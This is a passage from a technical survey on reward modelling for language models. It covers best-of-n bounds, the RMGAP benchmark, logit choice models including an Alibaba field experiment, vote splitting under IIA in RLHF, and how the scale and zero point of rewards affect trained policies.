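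The second term reflects the loss in quality from drawing too few replies. The quantity $\mathcal{E}_M$ measures how much of the comparison policy's probability exceeds $M$ times what the starting policy gives to the same replies. If the comparison policy often writes excellent replies that the starting policy almost never writes, a small number of draws will miss them even if the reward model is perfect. Drawing more replies reduces this term but increases the first, so for a given error rate there is a best number of draws.

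At ordinary accuracies, the bound does not limit how far the win rate can fall. With 85% accuracy and sixteen draws, $n\varepsilon$ is 2.4, but a win rate cannot fall by more than 1. This agrees with the earlier finding that a model with 87.5% accuracy can always pick the worst of sixteen outputs. At 99.9% accuracy, the first term would be about 0.11, before applying the unknown constant.

A better selection method would not help much. Sriraman and Block also prove that any method that can only draw replies and look at their scores will, in some cases, do about as badly as the bound allows, apart from the logarithm. The proof raises the true quality of a small group of replies that the method rarely returns, in a way that cannot be detected from the scores.

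A different method can remove the danger of drawing too many replies. It returns a random reply from the top $1/M$ of the draws, for some fixed $M$, instead of the highest-scoring one. The loss from the reward model's mistakes is then proportional to $M\varepsilon$ and no longer grows with $n$.

These results concern win rate, which ignores how much better one reply is than another. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a high average reward. A reply that appears once in a thousand draws hardly affects pairwise accuracy, but if it is far better than the rest, missing it may lose most of the possible gain. They defend win rate by arguing that developers learn about quality only through comparisons, and that the size of a reward may have no meaning beyond the order. Under a random utility model, however, how often raters prefer one reply to another does carry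 information about how much better it is.

### RMGAP

The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measures both pairwise and best-of-n accuracy on the same replies. Zhou and Li had language models write four replies in distinct styles to each of 1,097 prompts, then wrote new versions of each prompt, each of which makes one reply the most suitable. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model passes the pairwise test if it scores the suitable reply above one rival, and the best-of-n test if it scores that reply above all three.

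Among 24 models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a standard reward model, had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a general language model that Zhou and Li asked to rank the four replies, had the highest best-of-n accuracy, at 49.27%. Picking one of the four replies at random would score 25%.

The Skywork model's accuracy falls from 70% on pairs to 49.16% on best-of-n selection. Some drop is to be expected, because one mistake in a prompt's three comparisons is enough to fail it. At a pairwise accuracy of 70%, best-of-n accuracy could be anything from 10%, if the mistakes are spread one to a prompt, to 70%, if they all fall on the same prompts. If the three comparisons were independent, it would be 0.7 cubed, or 34%. The model's higher figure means that its mistakes cluster on certain prompts, so it selects correctly considerably more often than its pairwise accuracy alone would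 suggest.

Zhou and Li conclude that high pairwise accuracy does not necessarily translate into effective selection. Their results support this conclusion for models' absolute performance, but much less for their ranking. The fifteen models in the main text fall in nearly the same order whether ranked by pairwise accuracy or by selection performance. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places, and the pairwise accuracies within each pair differ by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

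RMGAP's design probably helps pairwise accuracy predict which reply a model selects. Every pair contains the reply that ought to win, so a model gets no credit for ranking the three unsuitable replies against each other. By contrast, in the worst case for sixteen replies, the model always picked the worst one, and all of its 87.5% accuracy came from pairs that didn't include that reply.

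## Choosing among similar options

Best-of-n selection scores each output separately, ignoring how the options compete. Such competition matters to a shop choosing which products to stock. In a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, forecasts from a model that accounts for competition earned more money than forecasts made for each product separately, even though the separate forecasts were more accurate.

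### Six products on a page

*Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning* (Feldman, Zhang and colleagues) studied a page that Alibaba customers see after collecting a seller's discount coupon. The page displays six of the seller's products, typically out of 100 to 2,000. Alibaba's existing system used machine learning to estimate each product's chance of being bought, multiplied that by the product's price, and displayed the six products with the highest results. The estimate for one product didn't depend on which other five were displayed.

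The rival system used a multinomial logit that included leaving without buying as an option. The logit calculated each product's utility as a weighted sum of 25 features of the product and the customer. The system then searched for the six products that would bring in the most combined revenue. For a week in March 2018, Feldman and colleagues randomly assigned customers to this system, to a machine learning system with the same 25 features, or to Alibaba's full system with hundreds of features. The experiment covered 10.4 million customer visits.

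| | Logit, 25 features | Machine learning, 25 features | Machine learning, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visit (yuan) | 5.17 | 4.04 | 5.16 |
| Visits with a purchase | 2.39% | 1.96% | 2.49% |
| Average price paid (yuan) | 216 | 206 | 207 |
| Purchases predicted correctly | 36.31% | 74.55% | 77.50% |

With the same features, the logit earned 28% more per visit. Most of the gain came from a 22% higher purchase rate, and the rest from slightly more expensive purchases. But when customers bought something, it was far less often the product that the logit had rated most likely of the six (last row).

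That comparison puts the logit at a disadvantage because each system predicted choices from its own displays. As Feldman and colleagues point out, a system could score well by displaying one attractive product with five unattractive ones. They also compared a logit with a simple machine-learning model on the same past sales from ten large sellers. Machine learning was more accurate for all ten, but the gap was much smaller than in the first comparison, with averages of 81% for machine learning and 69% for the logit. Both tests measured only how well a model predicts the choice among six displayed products, whereas the system's main task is to find the right six to display from hundreds.

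In a five-day test in September 2018, both systems had all the features. Customers who saw the logit's displays spent 3.37% more in total. Alibaba did not release the data on individual visits, so nobody could calculate accuracy for this test. According to the published version, *Customer Choice Models vs. Machine Learning*, Alibaba later used the logit for most customers in this setting.

### Products that compete for one purchase

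Feldman and colleagues attribute the logit's success to how it handles substitution. Suppose a shop has room to display only two of three products, X at 100 yuan, Y at 30 and Z at 80. Earlier, when it displayed all three, a sixth of visitors bought X, half bought Y, a sixth bought Z and a sixth bought nothing. Price times purchase rate is 16.7 yuan for X, 15 for Y and 13.3 for Z, so a system that scores each product separately would display X and Y.

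Under a logit, the strengths of X, Y, Z and buying nothing are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 1 to 1. If the shop displays X and Y, a fifth of visitors buy X and three fifths buy Y, for an average revenue of 38 yuan. If it displays X and Z, a third of visitors buy each, for an average of 60. Y sells well, but many of its buyers would otherwise have paid more for X. In general, the best display of a given size consists of the products with the largest values of

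$$e^{v_j}(r_j-z)$$

where $r_j$ is the price of product $j$ and $z$ is the expected revenue of the best display. Subtracting $z$ accounts for the sales that a product takes from the others. In the example $z$ is 60, which gives 40 for X, −90 for Y and 20 for Z.

Substitution probably does not explain the whole 28%. In the example, five visitors in six bought something, but on Alibaba only about one in forty did. A visit brought in about 5 yuan, and subtracting 5 from prices that average over 200 would rarely change which products rank highest. It is unclear how much competition Alibaba's logit assumed, because Feldman and colleagues fitted it after discarding 90% of the visits without a purchase, then scaled the estimates down to compensate. The experiment also changed the estimates and the selection rule together, and no test combined the logit's estimates with one-by-one selection to separate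 their effects. However, the logit's lead was smaller for sellers whose customers more often bought several products in one visit, which supports the substitution explanation.

The experiment shows that a model can predict choices less accurately and still lead to better decisions. Its findings on substitution are harder to apply to language models, because a chatbot usually returns one reply. When only one reply is chosen and prices don't matter, the best option is the one with the highest utility. Substitution would matter for a tool that suggests several drafts to a customer service agent, since near-copies of the best draft would waste space. Otherwise, competition between options affects a reward model mainly through its training data, when raters choose from more than two replies.

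### Two similar answers and a different one

The multinomial logit's formula implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The probabilities of choosing $a$ and $b$ have the same denominator, so their ratio is $e^{v_a}/e^{v_b}$ whatever other options are available.

Bierlaire's lecture *Nested logit* opens with the standard counterexample. Suppose travellers can go by car or by bus, with equal travel times, and half choose each. If the bus company paints half its buses red and the other half blue, a logit model that counts the two colours as separate options predicts that a third of travellers will drive, a third will take a red bus and a third a blue one. In reality, nobody would give up driving because of the paint, so half would still drive and a quarter would take each colour of bus.

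Suppose that two replies, A1 and A2, give the same advice in slightly different words, while B gives different advice, and that half of the raters prefer each kind of advice. Every pair is then a tie, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairwise choices gives all three replies the same utility. But if the same raters see all three at once, 25% choose A1, 25% choose A2 and 50% choose B. A logit model fitted to these choices gives A1 and A2 each a utility $\log(0.50/0.25) \approx 0.69$ lower than B's, even though the raters' preferences between the two kinds of advice haven't changed.

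The error comes from assuming that the random parts of utility are independent. Whatever makes a rater like A1 also makes them like A2, so the two replies split their supporters' votes. If a share $p$ of raters prefers A's advice and the menu contains $m$ copies of it and one copy of B, each A reply gets $p/m$ of the choices and B gets $1-p$. The fitted logit therefore ranks B first unless $p$ is greater than $m/(m+1)$. With two copies, more than two thirds of raters must prefer A's advice for it to rank first, and with three copies, more than three quarters.

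### What goes wrong in RLHF

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences over text violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because almost any message can be reworded without changing its meaning. In their simulations, 60% of people liked only one kind of message and 40% liked only the other, and the starting policy already wrote the majority's kind 80% of the time. They fit a reward model to the simulated raters' choices and then trained a policy on it. When raters chose between two messages, the policy, given enough data, almost always wrote the majority's kind, but when they chose from larger sets, it almost always wrote the minority's kind.

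A fitted logit has to match how often each kind of message wins. If it gave both kinds equal scores, it would predict that each wins in proportion to its share of the menu. In menus of four that contain both kinds, the kind the majority prefers makes up 66% of the messages on average but wins only 60% of the time, so the logit gives it a lower score than the other kind. A better starting policy makes this worse because it fills the menus with similar good messages, which split the vote.

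Xu and colleagues also trained real reward models on replies to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When each menu held one reply from each model, the reward model picked the preferred reply in about 70% of test pairs. When each menu held one GPT-3.5 reply and three GPT-4 replies, it tended to score GPT-3.5's replies higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%. The simulated raters chose a GPT-4 reply about 70% of the time in both formats, but when three GPT-4 replies split that share, each got about 23%, less than the GPT-3.5 reply's 30%. The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a real reward model, but it doesn't show how common the failure is, because it used a single question,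 simulated raters and a menu that favoured the effect.

The usual procedure of fitting a reward model to pairs and then maximising the reward largely avoids the problem. When raters compare only two replies, no third reply can split the vote. Duplicates also do little harm during training, because the formula for the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If ten wordings of the same advice have the same reward, their combined probability grows by the same factor as that of a single wording with that reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model, is equivalent in this respect. In the simulations, DPO works with pairs but fails when raters choose among more than two replies.

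Two other methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to produce a policy that reflects the diversity of raters' preferences, and it treats the logarithm of a reply's probability as its reward. If 60% of raters prefer one kind of reply, training makes each reply of that kind 1.5 times as likely as each reply of the other kind. With ten replies of each kind, the preferred kind makes up 60% of the output, as intended. With ten of the preferred kind and a hundred of the other, it makes up only $15/115$, or 13%. Sequence likelihood calibration, which pushes the probability of the chosen reply above that of the rejected one by a set margin, has the same flaw. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long replies, because a long reply can be worded in many more ways than a short one.

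### Learning from larger menus

Showing raters more replies is still attractive, because picking the best of five gives more information than picking the better of two. Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairwise preferences, but whether this helps depends on what the raters report.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the advice in A1 and A2, and 40% prefer B. If they report only their favourite, A1 gets 30% of the choices, A2 30% and B 40%. Counting each favourite as a win over the other two replies gives A1 30 wins and 40 losses against B per 100 raters, the same distortion as before. If raters rank all three replies, everyone who prefers the advice in A1 and A2 places both above B. A1 then has 60 wins and 40 losses against B, which matches the raters' preferences. According to *Beyond Pairwise*, the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, collected rankings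 and split them into all possible pairs, so their method would avoid this distortion.

*Beyond Pairwise* tests the alternative of training a policy directly on larger menus. Tang and Feng used two choice models, the multinomial logit and Mallows-RMJ. In Mallows-RMJ, an option's chance of being chosen depends only on its rank within the menu and falls by a constant factor with each place. The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval 2 benchmark questions on which an AI judge preferred the reply from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to GPT-4 Turbo's, before and after an adjustment for length.

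| Choice model | Feedback | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (DPO) | One pair | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| Logit (DPO) | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 |
| Logit | Best reply | 48.1 | 41.3 |
| Logit | Top two in order | 47.7 | 40.1 |
| Mallows-RMJ | One pair | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best reply | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top two in order | 53.0 | 42.0 |

For the logit, switching from pairs to the best reply raised the win rate by eight points but the length-adjusted rate by only 0.1, so the gain may come mostly from longer replies. Mallows-RMJ improved on both measures when it learned from the top two instead of a pair. Asking for more than the top two of five brought no clear benefit, perhaps because the order of the weaker replies is noisier. Splitting the top two into pairs did worse than using them directly, which is evidence against this conversion,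 even though it works well for A1, A2 and B.

However, these experiments couldn't have revealed vote splitting, which happens only when raters differ. A single reward model provided all the feedback, and if it scores A's advice above B's, it will choose A1 or A2 every time. Mallows-RMJ does not assume IIA, but it predicts the wrong effect for duplicates. If A is twice as likely to be chosen as B, adding a copy of A that ranks just behind it makes A four times as likely to be chosen as B, whereas real raters would divide their votes between the two copies.

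### Duplicates in pairwise data

Pairwise choices prevent vote splitting within a menu, but duplicates can still affect the fitted utilities when there are more than two kinds of reply. Suppose 60% of raters like reply A best of three and 40% like it least, and three quarters of each group prefer B to C. Raters judge every pair 100 times. A beats B and C 60 times each, for 120 wins. B beats A 40 times and C 75 times, for 115 wins. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first because it ranks replies by total wins when all pairs are compared equally often.

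If we add a copy of C, A beats it 60 times and B beats it 75 times, which brings their totals to 180 and 190. The fit now ranks B first, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B and the copy adds no new information. This couldn't happen if all raters shared the same utilities, because the reply with the higher utility would have a higher expected win rate against every opponent. It also can't happen with only two kinds of reply, as in Xu and colleagues' simulations.

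*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation of RLHF. With two options in the data, the trained policy almost always produced the one that the majority preferred. When a third was added, it almost always produced the other original option. The paper describes this as a violation of the voting-theory version of IIA, under which adding a candidate should not change which of two others wins. A Bradley-Terry model can satisfy IIA in its predicted choices but still violate the voting-theory version when fitted to preferences from raters who disagree.

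*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates and proposes a weighted version that is. Each reply's weight is the share of the space of possible replies that lies closer to it than to any other reply in the data. A comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two replies' weights. A reply and its near-copy together get roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. In the example, giving C and its copy half weight each restores the totals of 120 and 115, so A is first again.

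Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard and weighted fits on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model judged them, playing three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, descriptions about art ranked highest. The weighted fit barely changed. They chose this case to illustrate the problem and do not claim to know how common such duplicates are in practice.

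The weights also depend on a measure of similarity between texts, and the proof assumes that replies close by this measure have nearly the same value to every rater. This assumption is reasonable for two descriptions of Paris that differ by a synonym, but a correct derivation and one with a single wrong sign may look almost identical. Down-weighting them as duplicates would discount some of the most informative comparisons in the data.

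### Nested logit and the needs of a reward model

Conjoint analysts and transport economists have long had models that allow for similar options. The most widely used, according to Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), is the nested logit, which goes back to work by Moshe Ben-Akiva and Daniel McFadden in the 1970s. It groups similar options into nests and treats a choice as two successive logit choices, first of a nest and then of an option within it. The chance of choosing nest $l$ is

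$$P(l)=\frac{e^{\lambda_l I_l}}{\sum_m e^{\lambda_m I_m}},\qquad I_l=\log\sum_{j\in l}e^{v_j/\lambda_l}$$

where $\lambda_l$ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the options in the nest are more alike. As *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* explains, IIA then holds within a nest but not between options in different nests.

If A1 and A2 share a nest, B has its own, and all three have a utility of zero, the A nest's share of choices is $2^\lambda/(2^\lambda+1)$. When $\lambda$ is 1, this is two thirds, as in the ordinary logit. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, it falls to one half, the correct share for exact duplicates. But an analyst can't estimate $\lambda$ from choices on a single menu. If raters choose A1, A2 and B 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, A1 and A2 could each have a utility 0.41 above B's with $\lambda$ near 0, or 0.29 below it with $\lambda$ at 1. The analyst needs choices from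 different menus, such as pairs as well as triples, or must decide in advance how similar the options are.

Similarity can affect even pairwise choices. Under a nested logit, the odds between two options in the same nest depend on their utility difference divided by $\lambda$, so raters choose more consistently between similar replies. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, A1 and A2 share a nest, and the utilities of A1, A2 and B are 0.5, 0 and 0.6. A1 beats A2 73% of the time, while B beats A2 only 65% of the time, despite being better than A1. B also beats A1 52% of the time, but A1 has the higher average win rate, 60% to 59%, so a Bradley-Terry model would select it. That choice loses only 0.1 in utility. With many copies of A2 in the data, however, the model could select A1 even if B were almost 0.5 better, because most of A1's comparisons would be with similar, worse replies that it beats consistently.

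Mixed logit, which lets utilities differ from rater to rater, is another way to handle duplicates. If some raters value A's advice and others value B's, A1 and A2 draw their votes mainly from the same people, and no one has to assign replies to nests. Market simulators often use a related method. Sawtooth Software's *Randomized First Choice* reports that the method of that name predicted choice shares better than the company's other simulators on one dataset, but the company sells the software.

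*EBA Nested Logit Models* recommends the ordinary multinomial logit only when analysts know, or have checked after fitting, that IIA holds. This is probably too strict for a reward model that learns from pairs and selects one reply, because it never has to forecast how choices would divide among three replies. Its main risk is that the mix of replies in the training data changes how the model ranks them. Developers would therefore do better to check whether the selected reply changes when they remove near-duplicates than to start with a nested logit. Nests are also harder to define for free text than for cars and buses.

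If raters choose a favourite from more than two outputs, some correction is needed for vote splitting among similar outputs. Having raters rank all the outputs and then breaking each ranking into pairs would avoid the problem without a new choice model, but raters would have to do more work. If only favourites are available, mixed logit seems a better fit than nested logit, because differences in what raters want cause the vote splitting.

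## What choices leave undetermined: the zero point and scale of utility

Even if raters chose exactly as the logit model assumes, and developers collected unlimited comparisons, the choices would leave the zero point and the scale of utility undetermined. Comparing replies to the same prompt can't show whether they are all good or all bad. It also can't show whether raters who almost always pick the same reply like it far better than the other or are just paying close attention. Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the zero point or the scale, although some decisions depend on them.

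### Constants that cancel

Adding the same constant to every option's utility has no effect on choices, as the Bradley-Terry formula showed. Multiplying all the utilities, random parts included, by the same positive number has none either, because the highest one stays highest. To see what this means for the fitted utilities, write $s$ for the size of the random part, so that option $i$ has utility $v_i+s\varepsilon_i$. Dividing by $s$ turns this back into the standard model, which gives

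$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{v_a-v_b}{s}\right)$$

The choices determine the fraction but not $v_a$, $v_b$ or $s$ separately. If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, the fraction is 1.39. The utility gap could be 1.39 with $s = 1$, or 0.69 with $s = 0.5$, and more comparisons of the same kind could not distinguish the two.

The usual logit sets $s$ to 1 by convention. Its coefficients then express effects relative to the spread of the unobserved factors, according to *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for SAS statistical software. Noisier choices therefore shrink all the fitted utilities. Swait and Louviere (1993) warned in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison* that many marketing researchers had overlooked this. For example, a survey of hurried shoppers can yield smaller fitted utilities than a survey of careful shoppers with identical tastes.

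*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses another convention, making the weights that a person gives to several rewards add up to one. Fitted coefficients of 3 and 1 then become weights of 0.75 and 0.25, with a separate "temperature" of 0.25 for the person's inconsistency. This fixes the scale, but a different convention would have given it a different value.

Reward models have an extra freedom. Raters compare only replies to the same prompt, so developers can add a different constant $c(x)$ to the scores for each prompt $x$ without changing any predicted choice:

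$$\big[r(x,a)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,b)+c(x)\big]=r(x,a)-r(x,b)$$

In the SAS manual's transport example, a traveller's age is the same whether they take the car or the bus, so age can affect the predicted choice only by changing the difference in utility between the two. Similarly, a prompt's difficulty can affect the Bradley-Terry likelihood only by changing the differences between the replies' reward scores.

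Rescaling the rewards changes the likelihood but not accuracy, so fitting sets the scale according to how consistently these raters answered these questions. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither accuracy nor the likelihood.

Whether any of this matters depends on what developers do with the scores.

| Decision | Adding a constant to one prompt's scores | Multiplying all scores by a positive number |
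|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several replies to one prompt | No effect | No effect |
| Rank two policies by average score on the same prompts | No effect | No effect |
| Train a policy with a fixed divergence penalty | No effect on the best policy | Changes the policy |
| Keep the top 30% of replies pooled across prompts | Can change the selection | No effect |
| Accept every reply above a fixed score | Can change the selection | Can change the selection |

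### Scale and the launch of a smartwatch

In many conjoint studies, a common scale factor does not matter. For example, the amount the GPS buyer would pay for longer battery life depends on the ratio of two partworths, and doubling both does not change the ratio. *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, Eggers and Selove, 2019) shows that scale does matter when analysts use a survey to predict how competing firms will set their prices.

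Suppose that all customers have the same tastes, measure utility in dollars, and write $\gamma$ for the scale, which is $1/s$ in the notation above. If a share $P$ of customers buys a product at price $p$, a small price rise loses customers at the rate $\gamma P(1-P)$. Ignoring costs, the seller earns most when

$$p=\frac{1}{\gamma(1-P)}$$

For a product bought by a third of customers, the best price is $1.5/\gamma$, so doubling the scale $\gamma$ halves it at that share. When chance plays a smaller part in choices, a small price cut wins more customers from a rival, so competition pushes prices down.

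In their stylised model, two firms each sell one product, say a smartwatch in silver or gold. Most customers prefer silver and the rest prefer gold. One firm, the innovator, picks its colour first, the follower picks second, and prices settle where neither firm gains by changing its own. The innovator does best with silver whether the scale is very low or very high, but the follower does best with silver at a very low scale and gold at a very high one. When the scale is very low, colour and price have little influence on what people buy, so the follower loses little by competing directly and gains from offering the more popular colour. When it is very high, two firms selling silver would push each other's prices towards zero. By selling gold, the follower can instead charge the customers who prefer it nearly everything the watch is worth to them compared with buying nothing. At a cutoff somewhere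 in between, both colours are equally profitable for the follower.

Hauser and colleagues then tested whether ordinary choices in survey design can move the measured scale across such a cutoff. Their 1,044 respondents answered sixteen questions, each offering three watches and the option of not buying. The watches varied in case colour, face shape, band and price. Some respondents saw realistic images that they could switch between views, while others saw mostly text. Some also had an incentive to answer truthfully, since one in 500 would receive a watch, cash or both, worth $500 in total, based on their answers. Three weeks later, all respondents chose one of twelve watches, or none, in a task designed to resemble a real purchase. The table sets the scale to 1 for the mostly-text survey without an incentive.

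| Survey | Scale in the survey's own questions | Scale in the later task |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no incentive | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Text, incentive | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Realistic images, no incentive | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Realistic images, incentive | 0.86 | 0.61 |

In a market for silver and gold watches simulated from the survey data, the follower's cutoff was at a scale of about 0.6. At a scale of 0.8, a follower facing a silver watch earns 81 dollars per potential customer with gold and 73 with silver. At 0.4, with the same relative partworths, it earns 107 with gold and 113 with silver. The follower should therefore choose gold under the text-only survey's scale of 1.00, but silver under the scale estimated from the same respondents' later choices. With realistic images and an incentive, the scale estimated from the later task is so close to the cutoff that the choice of colour hardly affects what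 the follower earns.

When only the scale changes, the predicted price of the innovator's watch varies by 158 dollars over the range considered. Multiplied by the estimated 11.9 million Apple Watches sold in 2016, that difference comes to more than 1.8 billion dollars. This calculation is an illustration, not the valuation of an actual patent. But courts use conjoint studies to set damages for patent infringement, often holding the number of units sold and their costs constant, so a change in the predicted price would carry over to the damages. In a study of cameras, the equilibrium price likewise falls from 275 to 195 dollars as the scale rises from 0.6 to 1.2.

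Conjoint analysts usually check a model on a few questions held out from the same survey. Held-out text questions would be as easy to answer consistently as the rest, so checking against them would tend to confirm the scale of 1.00 and not reveal the drop to 0.35. Hauser and colleagues therefore recommend validating the scale on a task that resembles the market. They also report the hit rate, which is how often the model predicted the chosen watch, but treat it as evidence about the relative partworths because multiplying all the partworths by the same factor does not change it. With realistic images and an incentive, the hit rate in the later task rose from 24% to 39%, even though the scale in the survey's own questions fell.

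But the later task was still a survey. Its scale may be lower partly because it offered more watches, or because tastes drifted over three weeks. Realistic images also changed the relative partworths, making the watch band more important compared with price. The experiment is therefore better evidence that survey design changes the scale than that 0.61 is close to the scale of real purchases.

Reward modellers face a similar problem when they test on held-out pairs from the same raters. If a labelling task encourages a simple rule, such as choosing the longer reply, raters may choose more consistently, and the fitted rewards may be larger as a result. The larger scale would still fit held-out pairs labelled under the same rule, even if users with a real need for the replies would choose much less predictably.

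### Scale and the trained policy

The innovator in the smartwatch market can ignore the scale, and so can a developer who uses best-of-n selection. A developer who trains a policy is more like the follower. The standard objective, written here for a single prompt, is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

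One substitution proves the formula for the best policy given earlier, which, with $Z$ for its denominator, is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)]+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The sum in the second term is the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

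This is a multinomial logit in which each output has utility $\log\pi_0(y)+r(y)/\beta$. The policy produces outputs in the same proportions as a person who chooses by random utility, with $\beta$ as the size of the noise in units of reward. Doubling the rewards thus has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds DPO on the same formula, so DPO also has the problem of scale.

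Suppose a starting policy produces three outputs equally often, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The table shows what happens when the fitted rewards are equal to the true rewards, twice as large or half as large.

| Fitted rewards | Share of the best output | Expected true reward | Divergence | Reward minus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 67% | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
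| 0, 2, 4 | 87% | 1.85 | 0.66 | 1.19 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 51% | 1.32 | 0.08 | 1.24 |

All three reward models order every pair correctly, so their accuracy against the true order is 100%. Best-of-n selection also gives the same results for all three, such as an expected true reward of 1.79 with four draws. But the trained policies differ. The doubled rewards produce the highest true reward by moving the policy further from its starting point than the developers wanted. Both wrong scales do worse than the correct one on the developers' objective, shown in the last column.

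If the fitted rewards are all off by the same factor, developers can compensate by adjusting $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, tried values from 0.05 to 5 for their own method. If the rewards are all twice as large as they should be, doubling $\beta$ restores the intended policy exactly.

A scale that varies between prompts is harder to correct. Suppose two prompts each have the three outputs above, but raters judge the first with half the usual noise and the second with twice the usual noise. The fitted rewards are then doubled for the first prompt and halved for the second. With $\beta$ at 1, a policy trained on these rewards gets an average true reward of 1.59 over the two prompts, while one trained on correctly scaled rewards could reach 1.67 with the same average divergence. No single value of $\beta$ corrects the scale for both prompts, and we can't tell from the choices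 alone whether raters cared more about the first prompt or just found its replies easier to compare.

### Very good replies and slightly better ones

Even a correct logit scale may be a poor measure of how much an improvement is worth. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two replies that raters would prefer to a fixed reference reply 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their log-odds differ by 2.3, so training with $\beta$ at 1 multiplies the probability of the better reply relative to the other by about ten. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference. The reward model probably can't measure it reliably either, because its errors in utility are largest for such lopsided preferences.

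They propose training instead on the logarithm of the chance that a reply beats the reference:

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

This quantity rises almost one-for-one with the reward while a reply is well below the reference, then levels off above it. The likelihood of the better reply relative to the other now increases by a factor of only 1.01. The transformation preserves the order of replies to each prompt, so it changes neither pairwise accuracy nor best-of-n selection.

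This transformation makes the zero point matter. Without the reference score, rewards of −1 and 1 would become −1.31 and −0.31, a gap of 1. Adding 3 to both rewards, which changes no predicted choice, would shrink the gap to 0.11 and leave little incentive to improve. Subtracting the score of a reference reply to the same prompt cancels any such constant. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting policy's replies to the prompt.

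Scale also matters when developers add rewards from several models. Suppose one reply beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their summed log-odds are equal, so training on the raw sum favours neither. If the two judgments are independent, the first reply is good on both counts with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.45. Training on the sum of the transformed rewards multiplies the first reply's likelihood relative to the second by 1.8. A raw sum would also give extra weight to whichever property raters had judged more consistently.

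In experiments, the transformed rewards produced larger gains in helpfulness and harmlessness together than the raw sum at every penalty strength tested. An AI evaluator that was not used in training judged the results. The improvement supports putting less weight on the highest rewards, but other transformations that level off might have worked as well.

### Choosing replies to different prompts

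In ordinary training on untransformed rewards, adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ does not change the best policy, $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues prove this by noting that the constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator of $\pi^*$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. These offsets can still make training less stable, so developers often subtract a baseline.

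Offsets matter when developers compare scores across prompts. Suppose two replies to one prompt have qualities of 4 and 3, two replies to another have qualities of 2 and 1, and a developer wants to keep the best two of the four as training data. With correct scores, the developer keeps the first pair, whose quality averages 3.5. Adding 5 to the scores for the second prompt leaves every comparison within a prompt correct, but the developer now keeps the second pair, whose quality averages 1.5.

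*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures how well reward models make this kind of selection. It pools replies to many prompts, keeps the 30% that a reward model scores highest, and reports their average human rating separately from the model's pairwise accuracy. In its main dataset, HelpSteer, people had rated the helpfulness of each reply from 0 to 4.

Their training experiment isolates the zero point by splitting the usual squared error. Let $e_j$ be the score of reply $j$ minus its human rating, and $\bar e$ the average of these errors over the $n$ replies to one prompt. Then

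$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the gaps between replies to the same prompt, while the second depends on whether their average score matches their average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one group of models on both terms, a second on both terms with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and a third on the first term alone. They used 5,239 training prompts with four replies each and language models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and repeated every condition with five random seeds. The table shows the results on 1,123 new prompts.

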